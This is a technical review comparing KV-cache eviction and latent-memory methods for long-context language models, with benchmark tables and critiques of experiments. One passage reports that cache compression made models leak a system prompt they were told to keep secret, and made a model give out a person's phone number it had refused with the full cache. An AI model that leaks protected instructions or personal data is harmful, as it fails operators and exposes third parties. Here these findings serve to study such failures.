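The delayed version in the needle test also chose entries differently, using the queries of the answer tokens instead of SnapKV's observation window. A control on LongBench kept SnapKV's method of scoring entries and changed only the timing. Averaged over five models and budgets of 32, 64 and 128 tokens, SnapKV scored 35.3, both delayed versions scored 44.2 and the full cache scored 44.3, so the improvement on LongBench came from the delay.

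When the budget fell from 128 tokens to 32, SnapKV lost eight points, but the delayed version lost only 0.3. On summaries of government reports with Llama-3.1-8B, the delay raised the score from 22.3 to 32.6, close to the full cache's 33.8, although the model wrote about 99% of the text after eviction. It's not obvious how one more token could make 128 entries per head enough to summarize a whole report.

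Kang and Yoo suggest that the first tokens determine the direction of an answer, and that a compressed cache is good enough to continue it. They acknowledge that they infer this from ablations. One of their six models, Llama-3-8B, needed a longer delay before eviction. At a budget of 128, it scored 39.7 with a delay of one answer token, slightly below the 40.5 it scored with ordinary SnapKV. A delay of 32 tokens raised the score to 42.7, still below the full cache's 43.6.

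Even if the delay helps with the first question, it doesn't help with later ones. The extra token belongs to the first answer, and both the needle test and LongBench use one question per prompt, so neither tests this case. If a user asks about the captain and then about the price, the price could already have been evicted from the cache.

### Several facts, several instructions

An answer that depends on several facts is at greater risk. If each fact independently survives eviction with probability $p$, all $n$ survive with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.9$, the chance that four facts all survive is only 66%. The formula is only a rough guide, because facts in the same paragraph may well survive or disappear together.

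The needle tasks in RULER give some evidence. Park and Hwang ran them on Llama-3.1-8B with texts of 16,000 tokens, keeping a quarter of the cache:

| What the model must find | Full cache | SnapKV | KVzip | TaskPress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 100 | 81.2 | 62.4 | 100 |
| One number, with a few similar needles in the text | 99.4 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 99.6 |
| Several numbers under one name | 98.9 | 30.3 | 70.0 | 98.1 |
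| Several numbers under different names | 99.1 | 34.6 | 76.4 | 98.6 |
| One 36-character code | 100 | 3.4 | 29.2 | 44.0 |
| One number in a text full of similar needles | 100 | 17.8 | 82.4 | 10.6 |

SnapKV did much worse when it had to preserve several numbers. RULER gives partial credit, so a score of 35 means the model found about a third of them, and it would rarely have found them all. However, much of the drop appears in the second row, where the model needs only one number but the text contains others like it. KVzip, which scores entries without using a question, did no worse with several numbers than with one. The drop evidently depends on both the number of facts and how many similar items compete for space in the cache.

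The code in the fifth row is a single fact made up of many tokens, and losing any of them can make the answer wrong. SnapKV preserved almost none of these codes, although it handled short numbers fairly well.

Results are less clear for questions about real documents. When SnapKV kept a quarter of the cache, its score on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several Wikipedia articles, fell only from 58.6 to 55.2, but its score on MultiFieldQA, where a single document holds the answer, fell from 55.6 to 36.0. The HotpotQA drop may be smaller because models can probably answer some of its questions with no cache at all.

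A prompt can also contain several instructions, and eviction can remove one while leaving the others intact. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction methods on 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a certain language. They compressed only the instructions. The model stopped following some kinds of instruction at much lower compression than others, and the differences were larger when a prompt contained several instructions. With StreamingLLM, the model almost always followed the language instruction at low compression but soon stopped as compression increased.

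Chen and colleagues then studied system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company places before each conversation. Their prompts began with an instruction not to reveal the prompt, followed by the task. As compression increased, the models kept doing the task well but began to reveal the prompt when a user simply asked for it. At very high compression they revealed less again, because they had lost the text they were supposed to hide. SnapKV and StreamingLLM had kept most of the entries for the task and deleted more of those for the secrecy instruction. Putting the secrecy instruction last protected it better but made the models worse at the task.

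Making eviction remove similar shares of each instruction reduced the leaks with little harm to the task. The choice of tokens also matters. K-Norm, a method that chooses tokens by the size of their keys, already deleted fairly evenly but kept the wrong ones, and it did badly on both leaks and the task.

Eviction can also weaken behavior that a model learned in training. When Kim and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a person's phone number that was in its context, the model refused with the full cache but gave the number when only 40% of the cache remained. This is only one example, but a recall test would have counted that answer as a success.

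### KVzip: keeping what the model needs to repeat the text

KVzip replaces the unknown question with a task that covers the whole text, which is to repeat it word for word. A cache that allows this has lost nothing that was in the text. The method works as follows:

1. The model processes the text in the ordinary way and stores the full cache.
2. It then receives an instruction to repeat the previous context, followed by the text itself a second time. It doesn't have to generate anything, because the correct words are already there.
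3. Each cache entry gets a score, which is the highest attention weight that any token of this second pass gives it.
4. KVzip ranks the entries of all heads together, keeps the highest-scoring ones up to the budget, and discards the rest.

For entry $i$ of one key-value head, the score is

$$S_i = \max_{g,\,t} A_{g,t,i}$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the second pass, $g$ over the query heads that share the entry, and $A_{g,t,i}$ is the attention weight. Taking the maximum, where H2O takes a sum, should help with rare facts. A ship's name that appears once may be useful only when the model repeats that one sentence, but a single high weight is enough to save it. Predictable phrases need fewer entries, because the model can often continue them from its own knowledge.

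The attention weights for a long text would form a very large matrix, so KVzip scores the text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. For each chunk after the first, the instruction includes the last eight tokens of the previous chunk to show the model where to start. Kim and colleagues found that chunk size hardly affected accuracy. Scoring with only the first or last tenth of the text, or with the instruction alone, gave clearly worse results.

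Attention over a text of $n$ tokens takes about $n^2/2$ operations in the first pass, when each token can attend only to earlier ones, and about $n^2$ in the second, when every token can attend to the whole stored text. In practice, scoring took about twice as long as reading the text and used less than 2% more memory. By Singh's formula, scoring a prompt of 128,000 tokens on an H100 would add roughly 18 seconds to the nine needed to read it. The system scores each text only once, however many questions follow.

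A cache compressed to serve any question has less room for the entries that a particular question needs. Kang and Yoo compared repetition-based scoring with SnapKV's scoring when the question was visible. The entries selected by repetition missed 13% more of the model's attention during answering than SnapKV's selection did. SnapKV's narrower selection can therefore be better for someone who will ask only one question.

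### Preparing for likely questions

Repeating a whole text takes a lot of computation, and Park and Hwang argue that it is often unnecessary because people tend to ask one kind of question about a given text. TaskPress puts a short description of the expected task after the text, where the question would normally be. For a murder mystery, the description might mention physical evidence, suspicious behavior and alibis. TaskPress scores each token by multiplying the attention it gets from the description, averaged over neighboring tokens, by the largest number in its value vector. It then deletes the description and the low-scoring entries.

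A chatbot can write the description, and descriptions of two or three sentences worked best. If nobody knows the task in advance, a search program can work out a description from about 50 sample questions in 25 minutes.

On LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B, TaskPress scored 46.4 with half of the cache and 43.1 with a quarter, compared with 44.4 for the full cache. The classification task TREC inflates TaskPress's relative score, because the full cache scored only 27.0 on it while TaskPress scored over 60. Without TREC, the full cache averages 45.7, and TaskPress averages 45.1 with half of the cache and 41.7 with a quarter. SnapKV and KVzip both average just under 40 with a quarter of the cache, so TaskPress still leads them without TREC, but by less than when TREC is included.

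Its high scores on RULER also depend on a description that covered the needle tasks. With a description written for questions about stories, its score on a version of RULER with 4,000-token texts fell from 62.2 to 58.7. When a text consists almost entirely of similar needles, the description's attention spreads over all of them and the right one gets too little.

Bilal and colleagues try to predict the model's answer instead of the user's question. Their method, LORE-KV, has the model write a few short continuations of the prompt, uses the queries from these drafts to calculate how much damage each deletion would do, and throws the drafts away. With Mistral-7B and a budget of 128 tokens, one draft raised the LongBench score from 35.9 to 39.8, and further drafts raised it only to 40.3. The drafts answer the current question, so LORE-KV has the same weakness as SnapKV when the user asks another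 question.

### Computing new entries

All of these methods keep only original cache entries. The alternative is to store something new that makes up for what is missing. *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary eviction as irreversible and adds the intermediate option of keeping a token's key and estimating its value. The value can be estimated from the key because a layer computes both from the same hidden state. In five models, a linear formula predicted 69% to 94% of the variation in values from the keys. With memory for 10% of the cache, the method can keep the keys of about 15% of the tokens and the exact values of about 5%.

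Baek, Shin and Kong (2026), in *RestoreKV*, add eight learned tokens after the text. Before eviction, the model processes these tokens with small extra weights switched on, and they attend to the full cache. Their keys and values go into the compressed cache in place of eight ordinary entries per head, so the budget stays the same. In training, the model with the compressed cache learns to give the same answers as the model with the full one. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B on RULER with 4,000-token texts and hidden questions:

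| Method | 20% of the cache | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 33.8 | 20.6 | 12.7 |
| SnapKV with RestoreKV | 37.7 | 26.3 | 14.3 |
| KVzip | 91.4 | 80.1 | 38.2 |
| KVzip with RestoreKV | 93.5 | 88.8 | 73.2 |

The new tokens can't make up for SnapKV's selection of cache entries, but they help KVzip a great deal at small budgets. In one ablation, the eight tokens attended only to the entries left after eviction, and KVzip's score at a 5% budget still rose from 38.2 to 64.4. The deleted entries can't have contributed to that gain, which suggests that much of the information that seemed lost was still in the cache but the model wasn't using it. Letting the tokens attend to the full cache added another 8.8 points.

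Attention matching, a method by Zweiger and colleagues, goes further and computes a complete set of compact keys and values for each text. As Baek and colleagues describe it, the new entries should reproduce each head's output for a set of reference queries, and also the total attention that the text receives. With original keys $k_j$ and compact keys $k'_j$, the second condition is

$$\sum_j e^{q \cdot k'_j/\sqrt{d_h}} \approx \sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}$$

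Without it, a text reduced to a few entries would get too little weight compared with the words of the question. The reference queries come from questions and answers that the model writes about the text. Kang and Yoo report about 16,000 of these queries per head on one dataset.

Baek and colleagues compared a fast version of attention matching with their own method, RestoreKV, applied to an improved KVzip. With 5% of the cache kept, attention matching scored 52.8 on RULER and took 9.68 seconds per text, while RestoreKV scored 70.7 and took 0.74 seconds. Attention matching did better on long medical records at a larger budget. These figures come from the developers of RestoreKV, which competes with attention matching. Both methods store vectors that don't correspond to any word in the text, which makes them similar to latent memory.

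### Budgets that cost little accuracy

How far a cache can shrink depends on which questions the model must later answer from it. The scores below come from different models and tests, so each is comparable only with the reference score beside it.

| Method | Ready for | Budget and result | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVzip | Any question | 30% of the cache, little loss on most of 12 datasets | About twice the cost of reading the text, once |
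| KVzip with RestoreKV | Any question | 20%, RULER score of 93.5 (94.3 at 40%) | Under 0.5% more compression time, after about two hours of training |
| TaskPress | Questions of an expected kind | 50%, LongBench score of 45.1 without TREC (full cache 45.7) | About 1% longer until the first token |
| LORE-KV | The current question | 512 tokens per head, LongBench score of 41.7 (full cache 42.5) | 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as AnDPro, an earlier eviction method |
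| SnapKV, delayed by one token | The current question | 32 tokens per head, LongBench score of 44.0 (full cache 44.3) | 45% longer for answers of 32 tokens, 2% for 512 |

The figure for KVzip may be optimistic. In Park and Hwang's RULER test, KVzip averaged 85.3 with half of the cache and 62.2 with a quarter, compared with 93.5 for the full cache. They gave every head the same budget, while KVzip normally lets some heads keep more than others. They also stored numbers at lower precision and used texts four times as long as those used by Baek and colleagues.

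Fast KVzip reduces the computation needed for scoring by replacing KVzip's second pass with small trained networks that predict the scores while the model reads. With a sixteenth of the cache, it scored 46.7 on RULER, compared with 59.0 for ordinary KVzip, but adding RestoreKV raised Fast KVzip's score to 79.3.

When 30% of the key-value cache is kept, Llama-3.1-8B still needs 4.8 GiB of cache memory for a context of 128,000 tokens, and twice that for a text twice as long. KVzip also needs the complete cache before it can start deleting entries, so it saves memory only after the model has read the whole text.

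## M+ and SnapKV compared on the same facts

Wang and colleagues tested M+ and SnapKV on the same retention questions. M+ could still answer some of them after 160,000 tokens of unrelated text, while SnapKV did poorly when the fact was more than 30,000 tokens back. They conclude that storing knowledge in a latent memory works better than relying on a key-value cache. The test is good evidence that M+ retains facts for much longer than MemoryLLM does, but much weaker evidence about key-value caches. This is mainly because of how SnapKV was set up and because no model kept its full cache over the same distances.

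### The retention test

The test used 100 questions from SQuAD and 100 from NaturalQA, taken from those left after filtering with gpt-4o-mini. Each model received the passage with the answer, then a growing number of unrelated passages, and finally the question. The unrelated passages in both tests came from SQuAD's training set, where passage lengths are fairly consistent. Each is 300 to 500 tokens long, and about 400 of them separate the fact from the question at the longest distance. Wang and colleagues note that both datasets come from Wikipedia and so cover the same domain. Still, the target is the only NaturalQA passage in memory during the NaturalQA test, which may make it a little easier to pick out.

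M+ was compared with the original MemoryLLM, built on Llama-2-7B, and with Llama-3.1-8B using SnapKV. With SnapKV, the cache could hold 16,384 tokens and prompts could be up to 49,152 tokens long.

M+ did better than the other two on both datasets. The paper plots the results as curves but has no table of exact accuracies. Each point is based on only 100 questions, so small differences between the curves mean little.

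### When SnapKV chose what to keep

SnapKV normally reads a whole prompt, including the question, and then selects cache entries once. In this test, Wang and colleagues adjusted the cache "according to the newly injected distracting contexts", which suggests that SnapKV pruned it repeatedly as unrelated passages arrived, before the model had seen the question. The observation window would then have contained the end of an unrelated passage. Attention from a passage about medieval France, for example, would have been a poor guide to whether a ship's name should stay in the cache.

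A rough calculation shows what this would do to the target fact. SnapKV evicts nothing until the text exceeds the cache budget $B$ = 16,384. After that, each new passage of $p$ tokens forces out $p$ of the $B + p$ entries. If SnapKV is no better than chance at keeping the target, the expected share of its entries left after $n$ such passages is

$$\left(\frac{B}{B+p}\right)^{n}$$

If entries were evicted at random and passages were 400 tokens long, 44% of the target's entries would remain when the fact is 30,000 tokens back, and 14% would remain at the prompt limit of 49,152 tokens. So even random eviction would make the model start failing in about the range where SnapKV performed poorly.

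The paper's wording could also mean that SnapKV processed each prompt in one go, with the question at the end. It would then have kept at least a third of the entries and used the question to choose them. Failure at 30,000 tokens would then be surprising. In the needle test by Li and colleagues, a much smaller cache was enough for documents more than four times as long, though with another model. *ChampionKV* (2026) also tested SnapKV on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. SnapKV's average score on RULER was above 91 with 40% of the cache and above 94 with 60%.

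Repeated pruning before the question therefore seems the more likely explanation, and other experiments suggest that it hurts SnapKV. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) found that SnapKV loses more accuracy when the model reads a prompt in chunks of 8,000 tokens instead of 32,000. The passages in the retention test were far shorter than either chunk size. *PAIR* (2026) tested SnapKV in 65 conversations about long documents and found that its score fell from 0.455 on the first question, which had guided what it kept in the cache, to 0.341 on later ones.

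If SnapKV pruned the cache before seeing the question, both systems had to store the fact without knowing what would be asked, which is a fair condition for a test of long-term memory. But SnapKV was designed to prune with the question already in the prompt. A query-agnostic method such as KVzip would be a better comparison for M+.

### Distances that SnapKV's prompt did not cover

A fact more than 49,152 tokens back did not fit in SnapKV's prompt, so at 160,000 tokens the test compares M+ with a model that has no access to the fact. SnapKV's results are informative about eviction only between 16,384 and 49,152 tokens. At shorter distances the cache holds everything, so eviction can't cause Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes.

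The prompt limit came from the test's hardware and software, not from SnapKV itself. A full cache for 49,152 tokens takes 6 GiB and the model's weights about 15 GiB, but Wang and colleagues report that these prompts needed over 70 GB of GPU memory. Something else in the software must have used most of it. Yildirim and colleagues note that SnapKV's developers ran far longer prompts on a single 80 GB GPU, though with a different model.

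The most useful missing baseline is Llama-3.1-8B with its full cache. The model's weights and a full-length cache together take about 33 GB. Wang and colleagues ran it on 131,071 tokens when they measured speed, so their hardware could have handled the experiment. If the full-cache model did well on the retention questions at 100,000 tokens, M+ would probably be the less accurate choice for any text that fits in the ordinary context window. Its advantages would be handling longer texts and using less GPU memory.

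Wang and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B with a 16,000-token window as their main baseline because their training budget limited M+ to 14,848 vectors at once. Both models then attend to a similar number of vectors, which is a sensible control for studying the architecture.

The comparison is less helpful for choosing between the systems, because Llama's long context comes with the model and SnapKV needs no further training, whereas the first two training stages of M+ alone took roughly 6,700 GPU-hours.

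### Questions about whole books

The M+ paper also tested the models on LongBook-QA, a set of 351 questions about novels from the ∞-Bench benchmark. The novels average 192,000 tokens.

For the other test, LongBook Event QA, Wang and colleagues wrote new questions about the first five of these books. A program identified the ten most frequently mentioned characters in each book. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then went through the text in pieces of 4,096 tokens, listed the events those characters experienced, and invented five false alternatives for each event. The model being tested received the book and five earlier events, and had to pick the real event from six options, so random guessing would score about 17%.

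M+ beat every baseline on both tests, but none of the baselines could read an average book to the end:

| Model | Longest text it could read | Share of an average book |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,000 tokens | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with SnapKV | 32,000 tokens, with 16,000 kept | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model | 128,000 tokens | 68% |

M+ can write a whole book of average length to memory, because its store doesn't start deleting vectors until after about 297,000 tokens. When it answers a question, it attends to 12,800 memory tokens and up to 2,048 tokens of text. Wang and colleagues emphasize that M+ processed the fewest tokens of all the models, but this is true only if we count just the tokens it attends to when answering. The memory tokens were selected from a record of far more text than the two 8B baselines saw. A model that has read only the first tenth of a book can only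 guess when the answer is in the last chapter.

The comparison with Llama-3.2-3B is more informative because that model could read about two thirds of an average book with its full cache. M+ still outperformed it. Wang and colleagues suggest that questions about events depend on reasoning, which favors M+ as the larger model. They may well be right, but then the result doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The full-cache 8B model would have been the natural control here too.

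SnapKV did worse on LongBook-QA than plain Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000 tokens, even though it was given twice as much text. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that attention scores alone don't always select the right tokens. That is possible, but SnapKV had to discard only half of the cache, which usually reduces its performance only slightly. Wang and colleagues also don't specify which part of each book the models were given. If the two baselines were given different parts, one may have had more of the answers in its text.

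Event QA's 2,638 events come from only five books, and one book supplies 1,016 of them. The test therefore provides limited evidence about how well the results carry over to other novels, even though the number of events makes it look much larger than the retention test.

### GPU memory in the book tests

Wang and colleagues recorded the highest GPU memory use across both book tests:

| System | Peak GPU memory |
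|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with SnapKV | 32.6 GB |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 128,000 tokens | 30.4 GB |
| M+ | 21.2 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16,000 tokens | 19.2 GB |
| M+ with its memory pool on the CPU | 18.0 GB |

M+ needs only slightly more GPU memory than plain Llama-3.1-8B with a short window, and less if it keeps its memory pool in CPU memory. Moving the pool there saves 3,204 MB, close to the 3,200 MiB calculated for the 12,800 memory tokens M+ reads in each layer, at 256 KiB per token across all layers.

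M+ uses more memory than the 16,000-token Llama baseline, probably mainly because a memory token takes twice as much space as an ordinary token's key and value. Llama's key-value cache for 16,384 tokens takes 2,048 MiB, about 1,150 MiB less than the memory tokens of M+. The paper attributes the difference to M+ having memory tokens in every layer while Llama has only one layer of 16,000 tokens, but this can't be right, since a key-value cache also has entries in every layer.

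SnapKV's 32.6 GB is surprisingly high. The full cache for its 32,000 input tokens takes only 4 GiB, and the 16,000 tokens it keeps take 2 GiB. The original SnapKV code stores copies of the shared keys and values, so if Wang and colleagues used it, the compressed cache would take 8 GiB. That would explain part of the excess. A well-written implementation should need far less. The memory measured for SnapKV at 32,000 tokens is about what Llama-3.1-8B would need for its weights and a full 128,000-token cache, not counting working memory.

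### Documents that fit in the ordinary context

For shorter documents, Wang and colleagues did compare M+ with Llama-3.1-8B using its full cache. Both models read up to 16,000 tokens on six question-answering datasets from LongBench:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | M+ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 34.11 | 32.71 | −1.40 |
| HotpotQA | 44.72 | 38.56 | −6.16 |
| Qasper | 30.05 | 30.39 | +0.34 |
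| MuSiQue | 31.96 | 24.58 | −7.38 |
| MultiFieldQA | 48.86 | 46.32 | −2.54 |
| NarrativeQA | 25.19 | 24.12 | −1.07 |
| Average | 35.81 | 32.78 | −3.03 |

Wang and colleagues describe M+ as matching Llama on four of the six datasets, though it trailed by less than three points on three of those four. HotpotQA and MuSiQue account for about three quarters of the total gap. Their questions require combining facts from several passages, which fits the explanation that M+ writes each chunk with little access to earlier ones, whereas random dropping should hurt all six datasets. But 2WikiMultihopQA also requires combining facts, and M+ lost only 1.4 points there, so limited attention between chunks can't be the whole explanation.

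Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.39 with only 8,000 tokens of input, higher than M+ with 16,000. So for these documents, reading half as much text with a full cache worked slightly better than writing most of the longer input to latent memory.

The table has no SnapKV result, which would have been useful because the retention test and the book tests put SnapKV at such a disadvantage. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, SnapKV lowered Llama-3.1-8B's LongBench score by only 1.4 points. Those experiments used more datasets and let SnapKV see the question, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the table's. But they suggest that SnapKV may lose less than M+ when someone asks a single question about a document of moderate length.

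### What each system stores

M+ and SnapKV also differ greatly in how much information they can keep. M+ stores one vector of 4,096 numbers per layer for every two tokens, or 2,048 numbers per token per layer. Llama-3.1-8B's full key-value cache holds the same amount, so M+ saves GPU memory by moving data to the CPU rather than by storing less.

The original MemoryLLM saved space. The full key-value cache of its base model, Llama-2-7B, takes four times as much space per token as that of Llama-3.1-8B, so writing two tokens into one memory token reduced the data to a quarter. Llama-3.1-8B's cache is already that much smaller because its heads share keys and values, so the latent memory no longer saves space.

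The totals after 160,000 tokens show how unequal the retention test was. Wang and colleagues report that M+'s long-term store held 81,276 memory tokens per layer by then, and its pool holds another 10,240. The full cache is included for scale, although 160,000 tokens is more than Llama-3.1-8B officially accepts.

| System | On the GPU | In CPU memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M+ | 2.5 GiB | 20.8 GiB | 23.3 GiB |
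| Full key-value cache | 19.5 GiB | none | 19.5 GiB |
| SnapKV, 16,384 tokens | 2.0 GiB | none | 2.0 GiB |

These figures count only stored data, not the vectors that M+ temporarily copies to the GPU when it answers. M+ stores more data than the full cache mostly because its memory already contained 15,360 vectors per layer when the test began. It stores almost 12 times as much as SnapKV, which would not have had to evict anything with that much storage.

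GPU memory is scarcer and more expensive than CPU memory, so moving data from GPU to CPU memory helps. M+ also reduces computation by attending to only a small part of its store for each question. But neither benefit requires latent memory. *Hold Onto That Thought* mentions several methods that move the entire key-value cache to CPU memory. Comparing M+ with one of these would be a fairer test, because both systems could keep the whole text and would differ in how they represent and find it.

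M+ chooses vectors for its long-term store at random and eventually deletes them, so the store does not keep important facts permanently, contrary to Wang and colleagues' summary for general readers. The summary's other claim, that the store extends memory without extra GPU space, is roughly accurate.

Latent memories can be much smaller than those in M+. MemOnce, the system by Nie and colleagues, stores vectors from only the final layer and, in one configuration, compresses 512 tokens into 64 vectors. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, the whole model would store 512 numbers per token of text, compared with 65,536 for M+.

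A model can't necessarily use everything it stores. When Yan and colleagues reran M+ in 2026, its accuracy on NaturalQA after about 25,000 tokens of text was only three points above the floor, although the long-term store was far from full and M+ should still have had every vector it wrote for the passage.

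## Why latent memories fail to recall facts they still hold

To find out why latent memories lose facts, Yan and colleagues built the simplest one they could, without compression, deletion or extra training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read each passage separately, and the memory kept every hidden state from every layer. When the number of passages in memory rose from one to 20, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 9.4% on NaturalQA and from 77.6% to 19.0% on SQuAD. The memory still held every hidden state from the target passage, so the accuracy fell because the model failed to read them.

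Those figures come from a test that shuffles the stored passages after each update. In a separate diagnostic run on other NaturalQA questions, the target passage always came first. Accuracy collapsed once the memory held more than 2,000 tokens, or about four passages. It was much more stable when the model received the same kind of passages as one ordinary text.

### Passages computed in isolation

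Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse largely to positional misalignment. The model computes each passage's hidden states as if the passage came at the start of a text, say at positions 1 to 500, but may later read them at positions 5,001 to 5,500. They argue that this mismatch distorts attention, and that the distortion grows as passages accumulate.

The comparison with ordinary text changes more than position, however. In an ordinary text, each passage can attend to everything before it, whereas the latent memory stores passages that never saw one another. For Llama-3.1-8B, this isolation may well matter more than the position numbers. The model marks positions by rotating its queries and keys. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is

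$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

which depends only on the distance between them. Moving a whole isolated passage by 5,000 positions leaves all the distances inside it unchanged, so the model should compute the same hidden states in either place. When a layer reads stored hidden states, it also computes new keys from them, which it can rotate to fit their current positions.

The diagnostic supports this interpretation. The target passage came first, so the model read that passage's vectors at the positions where it had computed them. The first passage of an ordinary text also has nothing before it, so the target's vectors should have been almost the same in both conditions. The damage presumably came from the other passages.

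The StreamingLLM paper describes how language models put spare attention on the first few tokens of a text, which may explain some of these recall failures. If the model treats each stored passage as the start of a text, a memory of 20 passages could contain 20 sets of tokens that attract attention whether or not they are relevant. This is a guess that the experiments don't test.

### How much attention the right passage gets

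A second problem is that the question's attention has to cover more and more irrelevant material. Yan and colleagues measure this with attention density, the average attention that a question gives to each token of a passage. In a given layer, the density of passage $j$, which has $n_j$ tokens, is

$$d_j = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_{n_j}}{n_j}$$

where $w_k$ is the attention weight that the last token of the question gives to the passage's $k$-th token, averaged over heads. A variant averages over all tokens of the question.

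As passages accumulated, the target's attention density fell sharply, especially in layers 13 to 20. In most of those layers, the density's correlation with accuracy across the 20 updates was above 0.95.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If a question's attention were spread evenly, each token would get a twentieth as much when the memory grew from 500 tokens to 10,000. Accuracy also fell as the memory grew, and two quantities that both decline over 20 steps will usually correlate strongly. With ordinary text, the model kept answering fairly well even though the target's attention density also dropped substantially in layer 10, where it tracked accuracy most closely. Thinner attention alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse.

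### Layer 13 can still find the passage

Even when the model couldn't answer, its attention often showed which passage it needed. Yan and colleagues stored 20 passages, put the needed one at each position in turn, and ranked the passages by attention density. In layer 13, the needed passage ranked first 85.6% of the time (chance is 5%) and in the top three 95.7% of the time.

Most other layers were much less reliable. The next best, layer 9, ranked the target first 78.3% of the time, and layer 11 did so 60.7% of the time. With ordinary text, 20 of the 32 layers ranked the target first at least 95% of the time, and layer 13 always did. Storing passages separately seems to weaken the signal in nearly every layer.

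In the M+ paper, letting each attention head choose its own tokens worked less well than using a trained retriever. Yan and colleagues instead average attention over heads and whole passages, then use only the layer that retrieves best. This difference helps explain why their results appear to disagree with the M+ paper.

Their method, MemDefrag, uses this signal to rearrange the memory for each question:

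1. The model runs the question through the layers up to layer 13, with the whole memory in place, and calculates the attention density of every passage there.
2. It sorts the passages so that the one with the highest density sits right before the question.
3. It keeps the top few passages in every layer and leaves out the rest.
4. It processes the question again with this shorter memory and writes the answer.

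The passages it leaves out remain in storage for later questions. This requires no training, and the second pass takes little compute because it reads few vectors.

After 20 updates on NaturalQA, sorting alone raised accuracy from 9.4% to 22.6%. Keeping only the top passage raised it to 67.2%. A rough calculation suggests that this is nearly all that such a method could achieve. Suppose the model finds the right passage 85.6% of the time and then does as well as with a single passage in memory, and otherwise scores the floor accuracy of 14.6%. Its expected accuracy is

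$$0.856 \times 73.2\% + 0.144 \times 14.6\% \approx 64.8\%$$

which is close to the measured figure. Most of the remaining errors would then be questions the model gets wrong even with only the right passage in memory. It is hard to see how the missing facts could have been recovered so easily if the stored vectors had lost them.

Keeping more passages makes the target more likely to be among them, but it brings back the competition for attention. On NaturalQA, accuracy after 20 updates was 59.2% when the model kept four passages. Keeping one or two usually worked best.

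Other models behave similarly. The best layer for finding the target was layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 15 of 32 in Mistral-7B and layer 15 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, all between a third and half of the way up. The problem also occurs in larger models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.4% on NaturalQA after 50 updates when it read the whole memory, and 35.0% when it read only the top passage.

### Forgetting predictable words first

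MemDefrag also has to delete something eventually. Yan and colleagues gave it the same limit as MemoryLLM and M+, 12,800 memory tokens per layer, which it reached after about 26 passages. From then on, each passage gives up tokens in proportion to its current length. Within a passage, the first to go are those with the lowest self-information,

$$I(x_t) = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to token $x_t$ after reading the earlier tokens of the passage. In "the ship was called the Erebus", the second "the" is easy to predict and "Erebus" is not, so the name should survive longer. Unlike MemoryLLM and M+, MemDefrag deletes a token from all layers at once.

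With about 500 tokens per passage, each update past the limit removes about 4% of the tokens left from older passages. By the fiftieth update, the first passage should retain a little under 40% of its tokens. After those fifty updates, MemDefrag scored 37.8% on NaturalQA when it kept the top two passages and 20.8% when it deleted tokens at random, so the choice of tokens matters, at least on that dataset.

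It may be better to shorten the text before storing it. Yan and colleagues used LLMLingua-2, a program that removes less informative words, to halve each passage. Fifty passages then just about fit, so MemDefrag had almost nothing to delete. On SQuAD this lowered accuracy after 10 updates from 76.8% to 55.2%, but raised it after 50 from 25.0% to 38.0%. On NaturalQA the shortened passages also did worse at first, and by update 50 the two versions were level at 36.2%. (All of these runs kept the top three passages.)

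However, an uncompressed latent memory takes about as much space as a full key-value cache to store 25,000 tokens of text. The 12,800 memory tokens per layer take 3,200 MiB, while Llama-3.1-8B's full cache would take about 3,125 MiB, with nothing deleted and every passage computed in context.

### MemoryLLM and M+ in the same test

Yan and colleagues ran the public versions of MemoryLLM and M+ on the same 500 questions per dataset. These are the scores for M+ and for MemDefrag, which kept one passage on NaturalQA and two on SQuAD:

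| Updates | M+, NaturalQA | MemDefrag, NaturalQA | M+, SQuAD | MemDefrag, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.2% | 66.0% | 44.0% | 78.2% |
| 20 | 19.6% | 67.2% | 36.4% | 74.0% |
| 30 | 21.0% | 63.2% | 33.2% | 60.8% |
| 40 | 17.2% | 53.2% | 29.6% | 40.0% |
| 50 | 17.6% | 43.0% | 20.2% | 27.2% |
| Floor | 14.6% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

MemoryLLM scored 17.4% on NaturalQA and 15.4% on SQuAD after 50 updates. MemDefrag's lead on NaturalQA is far too large to be due to chance. Its lead on SQuAD is seven points at the end, even with the best of four settings. With only the top passage, MemDefrag scored 21.6%, practically the same as M+.

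MemDefrag's early scores are higher partly because, unlike M+, it doesn't compress passages when it writes them. The runs with halved passages give a fairer comparison. In those runs, MemDefrag scored 50.8% on NaturalQA and 55.2% on SQuAD after 10 updates, which cut its lead over M+ from 37 and 33 points to 25 and 11. This is only a rough correction, because deleting words isn't the same as training a model to compress. MemDefrag's instruction-trained base model probably helps it too.

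The diagnostic's explanation is less certain for MemoryLLM and M+. Wang and colleagues trained both to read vectors from separately written chunks, whereas the simple memory used a model without that training. After 20 updates, both trained systems scored higher than the simple memory on both datasets, even though they compress their text and delete or move vectors at random. Their training presumably helps them tolerate some of the interference.

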